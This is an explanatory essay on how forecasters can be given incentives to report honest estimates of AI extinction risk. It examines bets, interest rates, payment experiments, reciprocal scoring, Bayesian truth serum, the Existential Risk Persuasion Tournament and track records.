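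Colbourn's bets are better evidence. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one of his opponents describes a 2024 bet in which he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn or his heirs must transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. The opponent put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Most people would think carefully about stakes this large.

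But the donation also gave Colbourn a reason to accept the bet even if he thought extinction by 2027 was unlikely, as long as he thought €10,000 of campaigning in 2024 could do more good than €20,000 later. In the discussion under the bet, a potential bettor says the only loans available to them were secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. For someone in that position, accepting an advance payment is again partly a way to borrow.

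The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay. If Caplan thought there was a one in five chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs wouldn't pay, his expected repayment would fall from $200 to $160, and his annual return from about 5.5% to 3.7%. The risk of default is greatest with the people whose beliefs are most interesting, since someone who really expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. When the stake is $100, even a trustworthy bettor may care more about the publicity than the money. Yudkowsky's terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

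In theory, an organiser could use advance payments to fix the scoring rule. She would immediately pay each forecaster what their report would have earned if humanity went extinct, then settle the difference in 2040 if humanity survived. A forecaster who reported 5% would get $9.75 now and another $90 in 2040, while one who reported 0% would get nothing now and $100 in 2040. If forecasters didn't mind waiting, reporting honestly would again be their best strategy.

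But forecasters do care when they are paid. Over 13 years, a forecaster who thought the probability was 5% and discounted the future at 5% a year would earn most by reporting about 50%, because a higher report moves more of the money to the earlier payment. The organiser could add interest to the later payment, but would have to know each forecaster's discount rate. If the organiser assumed a rate of 5% and the true rate was 6%, the forecaster's best report would be 16%, more than three times the probability they believed.

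### Do interest rates reveal what investors believe?

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years, although he thinks anyone who took the danger seriously would. The argument is somewhat persuasive against people who expect extinction very soon. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction before 2030 should accept an annual interest rate roughly 18 percentage points higher than she otherwise would. But a 10% chance spread over a decade adds only about one point. That would hardly change most people's finances, and they would still have a 90% chance of having to repay the debt.

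The same reasoning applies to everyone who borrows and lends. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that investors who expected advanced AI soon would save less, either because they expected extinction and wanted to spend their money while they could, or because they expected AI to make everyone rich and saw little reason to go without now. In both cases lenders would demand more interest, so real interest rates should rise.

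Yet real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their paper. They conclude that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly wrong about it. The "EMH" in their title is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. If it holds here, interest rates are a kind of forecast by people who have money at stake and don't have to tell their colleagues what they think.

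Even so, this forecast is too imprecise to settle most arguments about p(doom). A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years would add only about a third of a percentage point to interest rates. Central banks, government borrowing and ageing populations can easily move rates by more than that. Low rates are therefore evidence against a high chance of extinction soon, but are compatible with the median answers in the AI Impacts surveys.

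Critics also doubt that anyone has an incentive to correct the rates. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' follow-up, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, points out that an investor can profit from spotting a mispriced share, but nobody will pay an analyst to work out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending. Investors who bet correctly would also have little use for their winnings after enormous growth, and none after extinction.

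A trader can profit before anything happens, so that objection isn't decisive. If other investors become more worried and 30-year real rates rise from 1% to 2%, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years loses about a quarter of its value, and anyone who bet against it makes money at once. But this rewards the trader for predicting other investors' fears, so she would lose money if the danger was real and they never noticed it.

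Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the link between growth and interest rates because economic growth isn't a single thing. That makes it harder to infer from interest rates whether investors expect a boom. It matters less for inferring whether they expect extinction, which would give people a reason to spend now whatever form growth would have taken.

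### Does paying people change their answers?

Losing outcome-based payment would matter little if people reported the same numbers without it. Several experiments have tested whether they do, using questions whose answers the researchers could check.

The clearest effects come from politics, where people have a reason to prefer one answer. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked Americans factual questions about the economy, such as what the unemployment rate was, in nationally representative surveys in 2004 and 2008. George W. Bush was president, so Republicans had a reason to make the economy sound better and Democrats to make it sound worse. Prior and colleagues measured bias as how much more often people made mistakes that flattered their own party than mistakes that didn't.

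Without payment, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. It was 6.1 points among people randomly chosen to receive $1 or $2 for each correct answer. The share of correct answers also rose, from 32.3% to 36.5%, so some people may have been thinking harder as well as putting loyalty aside. The experiment can't fully separate these two effects.

In 2008, Prior and colleagues gave another group no money, but told them that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was important to the research. That group's bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the group that got neither. So asking for accuracy seems to have reduced bias about as much as paying $2 an answer. Both worked roughly half as well when the questions mentioned President Bush by name, although that difference could be due to chance.

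In two experiments by Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. The gap shrank further when the researchers also paid people for admitting they didn't know. The second result may be relevant to surveys of AI researchers, many of whom have no considered estimate but still have to give a number.

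In sport, by contrast, real money made no visible difference to accuracy. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared prices on two websites where people traded predictions about American football. TradeSports used real money and NewsFutures used play money. Over 208 games in 2003, the average error was 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Perfect predictions would have an error of 0, and calling every game even would give 0.5.

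Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that real money gives people more reason to look for information, but also gives rich traders more influence, however poor their judgement. On a play-money site, the only way to become rich is to predict well. The play-money traders still had incentives, since the most successful could bid for a few real prizes worth several hundred dollars, and all of them could enjoy beating the others.

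Payment can even make reports less honest. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told University of Pittsburgh students the exact chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. A student who reported q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. This rule is proper, so reporting the true figure always gave the best overall chance of winning.

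*Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, found that when the researchers explained how each report would affect the chances of winning, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of students were consistently truthful. The false reports were usually too close to 50%. Students told the truth most often when they knew they could win money but didn't know how the formula worked. A later *Replication Report* confirmed the bias towards 50%, but it reanalysed the original data, so it doesn't show that other people would behave the same way.

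The formula makes this mistake tempting when an event is rare. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 1% chance of an AI accident. If she reports 11% instead, her chance of winning the prize falls only from 99.99% to 98.79% if there is no accident, but rises from 2% to 21% if there is one. This looks like a good trade if she forgets how unlikely an accident is. Overall, her chance of winning falls by one percentage point, worth 8 cents, and she publishes a risk estimate eleven times what she believes.

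The results differ partly because people in the experiments had different reasons to be inaccurate. The partisans wanted to make their side look good, and a dollar or two was enough to reduce that bias. The football traders had little reason to misstate their predictions, so real money had no such bias to remove. The students had no stake in the colour of the urn either, but they could misunderstand the details of the payment.

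The experiments also made different comparisons. Prior and colleagues compared payment with no payment. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared money with other rewards, and Danz and colleagues paid every group and varied only what the students knew about the formula. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid answers were more accurate than unpaid ones, so their results don't show that paying nothing is better. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a study in which Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon found that elaborate payment schemes didn't always produce better data than simply asking people online.

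### What this means for estimates of AI risk

Many forecasters would report their true beliefs about extinction risk without being paid, as many of the unpaid partisans presumably did. But if a forecaster has a reason to please an employer, donor or peer group, there is no accuracy prize to offset it.

When no payment can depend on the outcome, how much incentive for honesty a forecaster loses depends on what she believes and what she is tempted to report. If she believes the risk of extinction is 5% and is tempted to say 0.5%, an ordinary Brier contest with $100 at stake would have paid her only 20 cents more on average for honesty, so she loses very little. If she believes 50% and is tempted to say 0%, it would have paid her $25 more. Prizes paid only if humanity survives would be worse than no contest, since in the second case she would expect to earn $12.50 more by saying 0%. Organisers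 who include extinction questions in a tournament would do better to leave them out of the prize calculation and pay a flat fee for answering them.

Questions about AI risk are more like the partisan questions than the ones about football or urns, because an answer can mark someone as belonging to one side. Payment could therefore plausibly change some estimates, at least for disasters that leave people alive to be paid. No published experiment appears to have tested this by randomly choosing which forecasters to pay for accurate estimates of AI risk.

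Researchers could run such an experiment on a question like whether an AI system will cause an accident that kills at least 100 people by the end of 2028. For questions about extinction, they could still test the written appeal for accuracy, which costs nothing and doesn't depend on the outcome. The appeal might work less well than it did in 2008, because Prior and colleagues could promise people that they would find out at the end of the survey how many answers they had got right.

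## Can forecasters be rewarded for something other than the outcome?

Nobody can pay a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, but an organiser can pay her for predicting other forecasters' estimates, which can be collected within days. If all the forecasters are trying to work out the truth, her own best estimate may also be her best guess at theirs. But if she knows that few of the others share her estimate, the payment gives her a reason to hide it.

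### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed such a method for questions that nobody can settle, or that will take decades to settle. It works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters who did well on earlier questions, and divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster studies the question and predicts the other group's median forecast.
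3. Once everyone has answered, the organiser works out the two medians.
4. The organiser pays each forecaster more the closer she came to the other group's median, using the squared distance between them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope behind this with the idea of a Schelling point, which is the answer people choose when they can't communicate and each expects the others to choose it. If each forecaster expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

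Other answers could be just as stable. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer.

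Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know somebody will, to rule out the lazy answers. They also assume that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. This is doubtful for AI risk, because people who have studied the subject for years give estimates from below 1% to 99%. A forecaster who works hard and reaches 20% therefore has little reason to expect the others to agree.

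### A test on questions with answers

To find out whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate, Karger and colleagues tried it on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021 they asked people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the temperature in New York, the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. Their main analysis covered 1,284 people, randomly divided into three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes would each win $100. In another, the same prizes would go to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The researchers told the third group that they would choose its winners at random.

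They measured each person's errors relative to the third group's, so lower scores meant greater accuracy. The median score was −0.53 with prizes for matching the outcome, −0.52 with prizes for matching the panel and −0.34 with the lottery. The difference between the first two scores could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also graded the range of values each person thought plausible, the group paid for matching the outcome did slightly better, at −0.61 against −0.51.

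Reciprocal scoring therefore improved accuracy almost as much as paying for the outcome did. Both sets of prizes may have made people try harder, since the median participant spent 41 minutes on the survey when paid for matching the outcome, 44 when paid for matching the panel and 37 when paid for neither. But few people would lose their colleagues' respect over an unusual forecast of New York's temperature. Participants also had little reason to expect the superforecasters to be wrong in a particular direction, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a forecaster thinks the panel is badly mistaken.

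In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had also used the method to compare policies against COVID-19. Two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die that year under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, and earned a bonus for matching the other team's median. Their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nobody can check most of those estimates, because they concern things that didn't happen. However, the participants' median forecast of deaths without any new policy was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000, so close agreement between teams does not guarantee accuracy.

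### Paid to write 1%

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster, but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If the organiser uses reciprocal scoring and pays $100 minus $100 times the squared distance from that median, she expects to earn $3.61 more by reporting 1% than by reporting her actual belief. In an ordinary Brier contest with the same stakes, on a question that would eventually resolve, she would instead expect to earn $3.61 more by reporting 20%.

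The incentive can also push estimates up. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% but expects a panel of safety researchers to say 20% would earn the same $3.61 by writing 20%.

Karger and colleagues allow for the possibility that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. In their model, if α is how much a forecaster cares about being right and π is the size of the prize, then

best report = (α × her own estimate + π × the forecast she expects from the others) / (α + π).

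The original model assumes that a forecaster expects the others' average to equal her own estimate, in which case her best report under the formula is always what she believes. A forecaster who believes 20% but expects the others to average 1% would report 10.5% if she cared equally about the truth and the prize, and 5.75% if the prize mattered three times as much to her as the truth. A larger prize, which makes forecasters work harder in the original model, would here also move her report further from her belief.

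Some forecasters have admitted to this kind of shading. After the COVID-19 tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey from Karger and colleagues. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, but seven said they had sometimes reported something else. The most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four respondents suspected that the other group was biased.

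This is unusually direct evidence that an incentive changed what forecasters reported. The seven said their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average, which Karger and colleagues consider minimal. But they were predicting the answers of people much like themselves. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% and expects the panel to say 1% would have to change her answer far more to match the panel's.

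### Asking for both numbers

An organiser can reduce the problem by asking each forecaster both what she thinks the probability is and what she expects the other group to say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls this shadowing. The forecaster in the example can honestly answer 20% to the first question and 1% to the second. The organiser can also see from the gap that she knows she disagrees with the others.

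The drawback is that the prize then depends only on the second answer. Working on the paid question may help her think more carefully about the unpaid one. But if she fears her colleagues will see her own estimate, she can still misstate it without losing money.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would also want superforecasters in the groups, partly because their good records give other forecasters a reason to expect careful and unbiased work. To discourage laziness, the researchers would require everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions. They would also keep team membership anonymous so that friends couldn't coordinate their answers.

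They suggest using large teams to deal with private information. Suppose a forecaster has found an important article in an obscure language, and thinks each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%, so she should use it in her prediction. A large team is less helpful when the forecaster is an employee of an AI company who has seen confidential test results. If each person on the other team has an independent 0.1% chance of learning about them, there is a 95% chance that nobody does, and the employee will probably do better by ignoring what she knows.

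These safeguards are part of a broader case for grading judgements that nobody can check against an outcome. Karger and colleagues point out that forecasters could learn within days how well they predicted another team's view of the year 2050. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts with strong theories made bolder long-range forecasts inside their own fields, and he suspected that the long wait for results had encouraged them. Quick feedback might therefore make people more careful. But a forecaster whose prediction was far from the other team's median learns only what that team thinks, and Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth".

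The paper also considers whether organisers should penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, since missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm. It rejects this because forecasters would then have a reason to publish numbers higher than they believe. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, the paper recommends that researchers teach them why small risks can matter instead of inflating the forecasts.

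### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the majority's view. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward people for holding a minority view if that view is more common than expected.

Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The score for an answer is then

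ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions (specifically, the geometric average). Suppose 20% of researchers choose "at least 10% risk" and the average prediction was 10%. Everyone who chose that answer earns ln 2, or about 0.69. The other 80% chose an answer that respondents had expected 90% to choose, so they earn ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions, which discourages them from making an answer look surprising by predicting a low share for it.

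The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose everyone in a large department initially believes that the share of members with a high estimate of the risk, meaning 10% or more, is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. A member with a high estimate has some evidence for the larger share, so she should expect about 25% of her colleagues to have one too. A member without a high estimate should expect about 19%. Members with high estimates therefore expect their answer to be more common than the department predicts on average.

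In this example, a member with a high estimate expects to earn 0.12 by reporting it and lose 0.07 by denying it. A member with a low estimate expects to earn 0.01 by reporting it and lose 0.20 by pretending to hold a high one. Both therefore do best by being honest if everyone else is honest.

Prelec's proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they begin with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it. If these assumptions fail, an honest answer may not earn the highest expected score. For example, suppose a few worried researchers are constantly in the news, and a researcher who shares their view thinks the coverage has led her colleagues to overestimate how common it is. She expects 5% of respondents to give a high estimate, but expects them to predict 10%. She would then expect to lose about 0.69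 points by answering honestly and to gain about 0.05 by denying that her estimate is high. She also has to trust the others to answer honestly, because false answers would change the shares on which her score depends.

The best-known field test of Bayesian truth serum asked about questionable research practices rather than forecasts. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists and published the results in 2012. They told some respondents that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by Bayesian truth serum. In that group, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% in the comparison group. The share who admitted falsifying data was 1.7%, compared with 0.6%.

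Those differences suggest that the method can get professionals to give answers they would otherwise withhold, even in an anonymous survey. Some of the effect may have come from telling people that somebody would judge their honesty, because most respondents probably didn't work through the formula. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method also made answers to online surveys more honest. No published survey of AI researchers appears to have used the method to ask about extinction. If one did, the method would reward researchers for revealing what they believed, whether or not the belief was well founded.

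### Markets that settle themselves

In a self-resolving prediction market, the organiser uses the last forecast in place of the outcome. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a version in 2023 in which forecasters report a probability one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports. The market has some chance of closing after each report. When it closes, the organiser uses the final report to set the pay of all but the last few forecasters.

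The last forecaster should be better informed than the others because she has seen all their reports. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if they expect everyone else to be honest. But a forecaster who believes the probability is 20%, and expects the last forecaster to report 1% regardless of the earlier reports, has much the same reason to report 1% as under reciprocal scoring.

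### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for AI risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, who wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute, says there were 169 participants, about half from each group.

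The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then combined these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team could read another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their estimates throughout.

The organisers offered rewards for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and prizes for well-argued written explanations. For years after 2030, they asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the superforecasters and experts would say, and they graded those predictions with a reciprocal score. Hadshar describes the results as the first incentivised public forecasts by superforecasters of existential risk from AI. But for extinction by 2100, the reciprocal score rewarded participants for predicting other people's estimates,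 and honestly stating their own beliefs didn't improve it.

Superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 29 AI experts gave a median of 3%. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. For extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.0001% for superforecasters and 0.02% for the experts. Prizes that only survivors could collect would hardly explain such low numbers, because with $100 at stake, honestly reporting 0.02% would cost a forecaster far less than a cent.

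Much of the debate was about whether AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Some participants pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*) that neither group substantially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on long-range questions, where they faced less risk of being embarrassed by the outcome.

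Different expectations about the speed of AI progress don't fully explain the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was still only 1%, compared with 6% for the experts. Yet when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

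If participants had felt strong pressure to agree with everyone on their mixed teams, their estimates should have moved closer together. They didn't, which is some evidence against strong herding across the two groups. It doesn't rule out herding within each group, because experts could have stayed near 3% and superforecasters near 0.4% to please their own peers.

### Were the best predictors of other people also right about AI?

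Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Median estimate | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
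| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

One explanation is that forecasters who are skilled at weighing evidence may be better at judging both people and AI. Hadshar says there is evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also make more accurate short-range forecasts. If that accuracy extends to forecasts for 2100, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But the tournament's short-run questions offer little support for this, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on them wasn't correlated with beliefs about existential risk.

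Conformity is another possible explanation. People who pay close attention to what others think may predict their views well and also be influenced by them. This could explain low estimates among superforecasters, but it fits the AI experts less well. If the top five experts had conformed to their own profession, their median should have been close to 3%, but it was 0.24%. They might have been conforming to the superforecasters, although five people are too few to tell.

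The makeup of the panel could also produce the pattern without any difference in skill. Suppose one participant puts the risk at 0.4%, another puts it at 10%, and both assume that everyone agrees with them. The first would get an almost perfect score for predicting superforecasters whose median is 0.38%, but the second would do so if the panel were made up of safety researchers with a median of 10%. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were especially worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, as they would if they assumed that others agreed with them.

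Superforecasters' familiarity with one another may also have mattered. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting what the experts would say, and that superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have known what their friends would say about AI without knowing more than the experts about AI itself.

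To separate these explanations, an organiser could ask participants to predict the answers of several panels with very different views, including one of safety researchers and one of people who think the danger is negligible. To predict all of them well, a participant would have to understand why people disagree, rather than assume that everyone shares her opinion. If participants who managed this still gave lower estimates than the rest, the panel's makeup would be a much less likely explanation.

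### Paying for arguments that change minds

An organiser can also reward a forecaster for persuading other people. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose measuring how much an explanation improves its readers' Brier scores. If it persuades a reader to lower her forecast from 20% to 10% and the event doesn't happen, her Brier loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the writer gains 0.03 points. If the event does happen, her loss rises from 0.64 to 0.81, and the writer loses 0.17 points. A persuasive writer with bad arguments would therefore tend to lose points, but only on questions that eventually resolve. On questions about extinction, somebody has to judge the arguments directly.

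Funders tried rewarding something other than the outcome in 2022 and 2023. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. An entrant could win a large prize by persuading the fund to lower that figure below 7% or raise it above 35%. If the arrival of such AI is not assumed, the fund's estimate for 2070 was 5.8% and the lower prize threshold was 1.4%, according to Hadshar.

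These terms rewarded people for disagreeing with the fund, so they could have encouraged entrants whose estimates were unpopular with it. They also gave people a reason to exaggerate, because someone who believed the figure should be 12% would have had to argue for one below 7% to reach a threshold.

The fund's staff were to decide whether an essay had changed their minds. As a check, the fund promised that a panel of superforecasters would independently judge some entries. FTX collapsed that November, before the entry deadline, and the fund never awarded the prizes.

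Open Philanthropy revived the idea in its 2023 essay contest, but without thresholds. A panel of its staff judged how much each essay informed their thinking about when artificial general intelligence would arrive and whether it would lead to catastrophe. They awarded two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. One of the $50,000 prizes went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for their argument about interest rates. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outpace people's control over it.

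The judges said they didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. A contest like this rewards useful arguments, whatever the writer thinks the risk is. A researcher who thinks the risk is 15% can win by making the best case for 1%, and readers can assess that case without knowing what she believes.

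## Do track records change who is believed and who dares to disagree?

A researcher who wins a prize for her essay on AI risk has shown that she can argue well, but she needs a track record, meaning her past forecasts and their outcomes, to show that she can forecast well. If she was right before when her colleagues were wrong, they have a reason to listen to her next unpopular estimate, and she may feel safer publishing it. But a track record takes a long time to build when the events are rare, and many of the experts the public hears from became famous without having a good track record.

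### Judging results or judging reasoning

An organisation can judge forecasters by how their forecasts turn out (outcome accountability) or by how they reached them (process accountability). Many psychologists prefer process accountability, because people who answer only for results can be punished for bad luck and may think less clearly under the strain.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, worked with colleagues in 2014 and 2015 to compare scoring forecasters for accuracy with scoring them for good practice. Over ten months, 1,850 people with the same training forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive scores for accuracy, for good practice, or for both, weighted equally. Scores for good practice depended partly on habits like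 updating often and partly on how useful other forecasters found their written reasoning.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and graded the averages with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The group judged on results scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the group judged on reasoning 0.33. The gap between the results and reasoning groups grew during the season, which suggests that people who were judged on their results learned more from them. The differences between individuals were smaller.

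People judged on reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations than people judged on results. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the first group, compared with 8.2% for the second. But when readers changed a forecast, it improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

Process accountability is the only kind available for forecasts of extinction. The tournament suggests that it would make forecasters better at explaining their forecasts, but less accurate than if they could learn from outcomes.

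Judging researchers by their reasoning could also discourage dissent. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, gave people a task in which they learned to make predictions from several clues. Process accountability led them to follow prescribed rules too closely, while outcome accountability led them to stray too far. A researcher whose colleagues grade her reasoning may therefore adopt their methods and reach the same forecast. One judged by her results has more reason to disagree with her colleagues, even when they are right.

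### When forecasters know what the audience thinks

People also report different views depending on who will hear them. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some knew their answers would stay anonymous. Others expected to justify them in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know.

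Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position. In this half, the anonymous participants averaged 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores were more liberal. Those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37. Those who expected a stranger with unknown views didn't shift in either direction, but they considered more sides of each issue, presumably because they couldn't tell which objections to prepare for.

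Participants' written thoughts shifted along with their stated positions and explained part of the change in those positions, even though the researchers had promised to keep the thoughts confidential. Some participants may have persuaded themselves while preparing for the conversation. If AI researchers do the same, an anonymous survey would miss part of the effect of the pressure on them, because their private estimates would already have changed.

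In *Do the Right Thing*, professionals from several advertising agencies did something similar in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information their own side would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions but isn't always good for them.

An AI safety organisation that wants independent estimates could therefore ask its forecasters to justify their estimates to a reviewer whose own estimate they don't know. This would be difficult in a field where most people know what their colleagues think.

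### Famous experts

Tetlock tested whether the public mostly listens to people with good records by collecting and scoring thousands of predictions from hundreds of experts on politics over twenty years. He published the results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*. He later wrote in *The Problem with Punditry* that they were closer to the view of sceptics, who suspect that the media choose voices for their popular appeal and that fame may go with lower accuracy.

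CNNMoney's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) summarises the finding as "the more famous the experts, the worse they performed". Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes a narrower claim from the book, that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Neither version shows that fame makes anyone a worse forecaster, since journalists may prefer confident people.

Bold forecasters also benefit because people tend to remember correct predictions better than wrong ones. Suppose ten commentators each announce a 90% chance of a different political upheaval, and the true chance of each is 10%. On average, one of the upheavals happens, and the commentator who predicted it looks prescient. But the commentators' expected Brier loss, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, is 0.73 per forecast, compared with 0.09 if they had all said 10%.

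Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that the experts he calls hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, made a disproportionate share of the most spectacular correct predictions. But he said they were clearly less accurate on average than foxes, who draw on many ideas.

Experts who are doing well without a track record have little reason to start one. *Book Review Expert Political Judgment* (2019) quotes Tetlock as writing that such people would have to be "exceptionally honest or masochistic" to let anyone score their predictions. He also expected that if fair rating systems appeared, people who did badly in them would soon set up more favorable ones.

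### How many questions a record needs

A forecaster who agrees to be scored may still wait years for the scores to mean much. Suppose she puts each of a series of unrelated disasters at 5%, while a colleague who believes the same thing shades her own estimates to 0.5%. If 5% is right, each question that resolves adds, on average,

0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.005) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.995) ≈ 0.071

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the honest forecaster. This is the same 0.071 by which her colleague's shading worsened the expected logarithmic score. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3, so the evidence reaches that level on average after 42 independent questions.

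Even then, the record depends heavily on luck, because only about two of the 42 disasters should happen.

| Disasters among the 42 questions | Chance of this if each risk is really 5% | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.5%, by 7 to 1 |
| One | 26% | 5%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Two | 28% | 5%, by 16 to 1 |
| Three or more | 35% | 5%, by more than 160 to 1 |

The honest forecaster therefore has only about a one in three chance of reaching 20 to 1 after 42 questions, and a 12% chance of looking much worse than her colleague. She would need a little over 200 questions for a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

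It takes even longer to catch someone who exaggerates a small risk. If the true risk were 0.5% each time, it would take about 87 questions for the evidence against a forecaster who said 5% to average 20 to 1. About four questions would be enough to distinguish someone who rightly says 50% from someone who says 5%.

Few people publish 42 forecasts of unrelated disasters. A perfectly calibrated person, whose 5% forecasts come true 5% of the time, could make twenty such forecasts and still have a 36% chance that none came true.

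### Scoring people who warn

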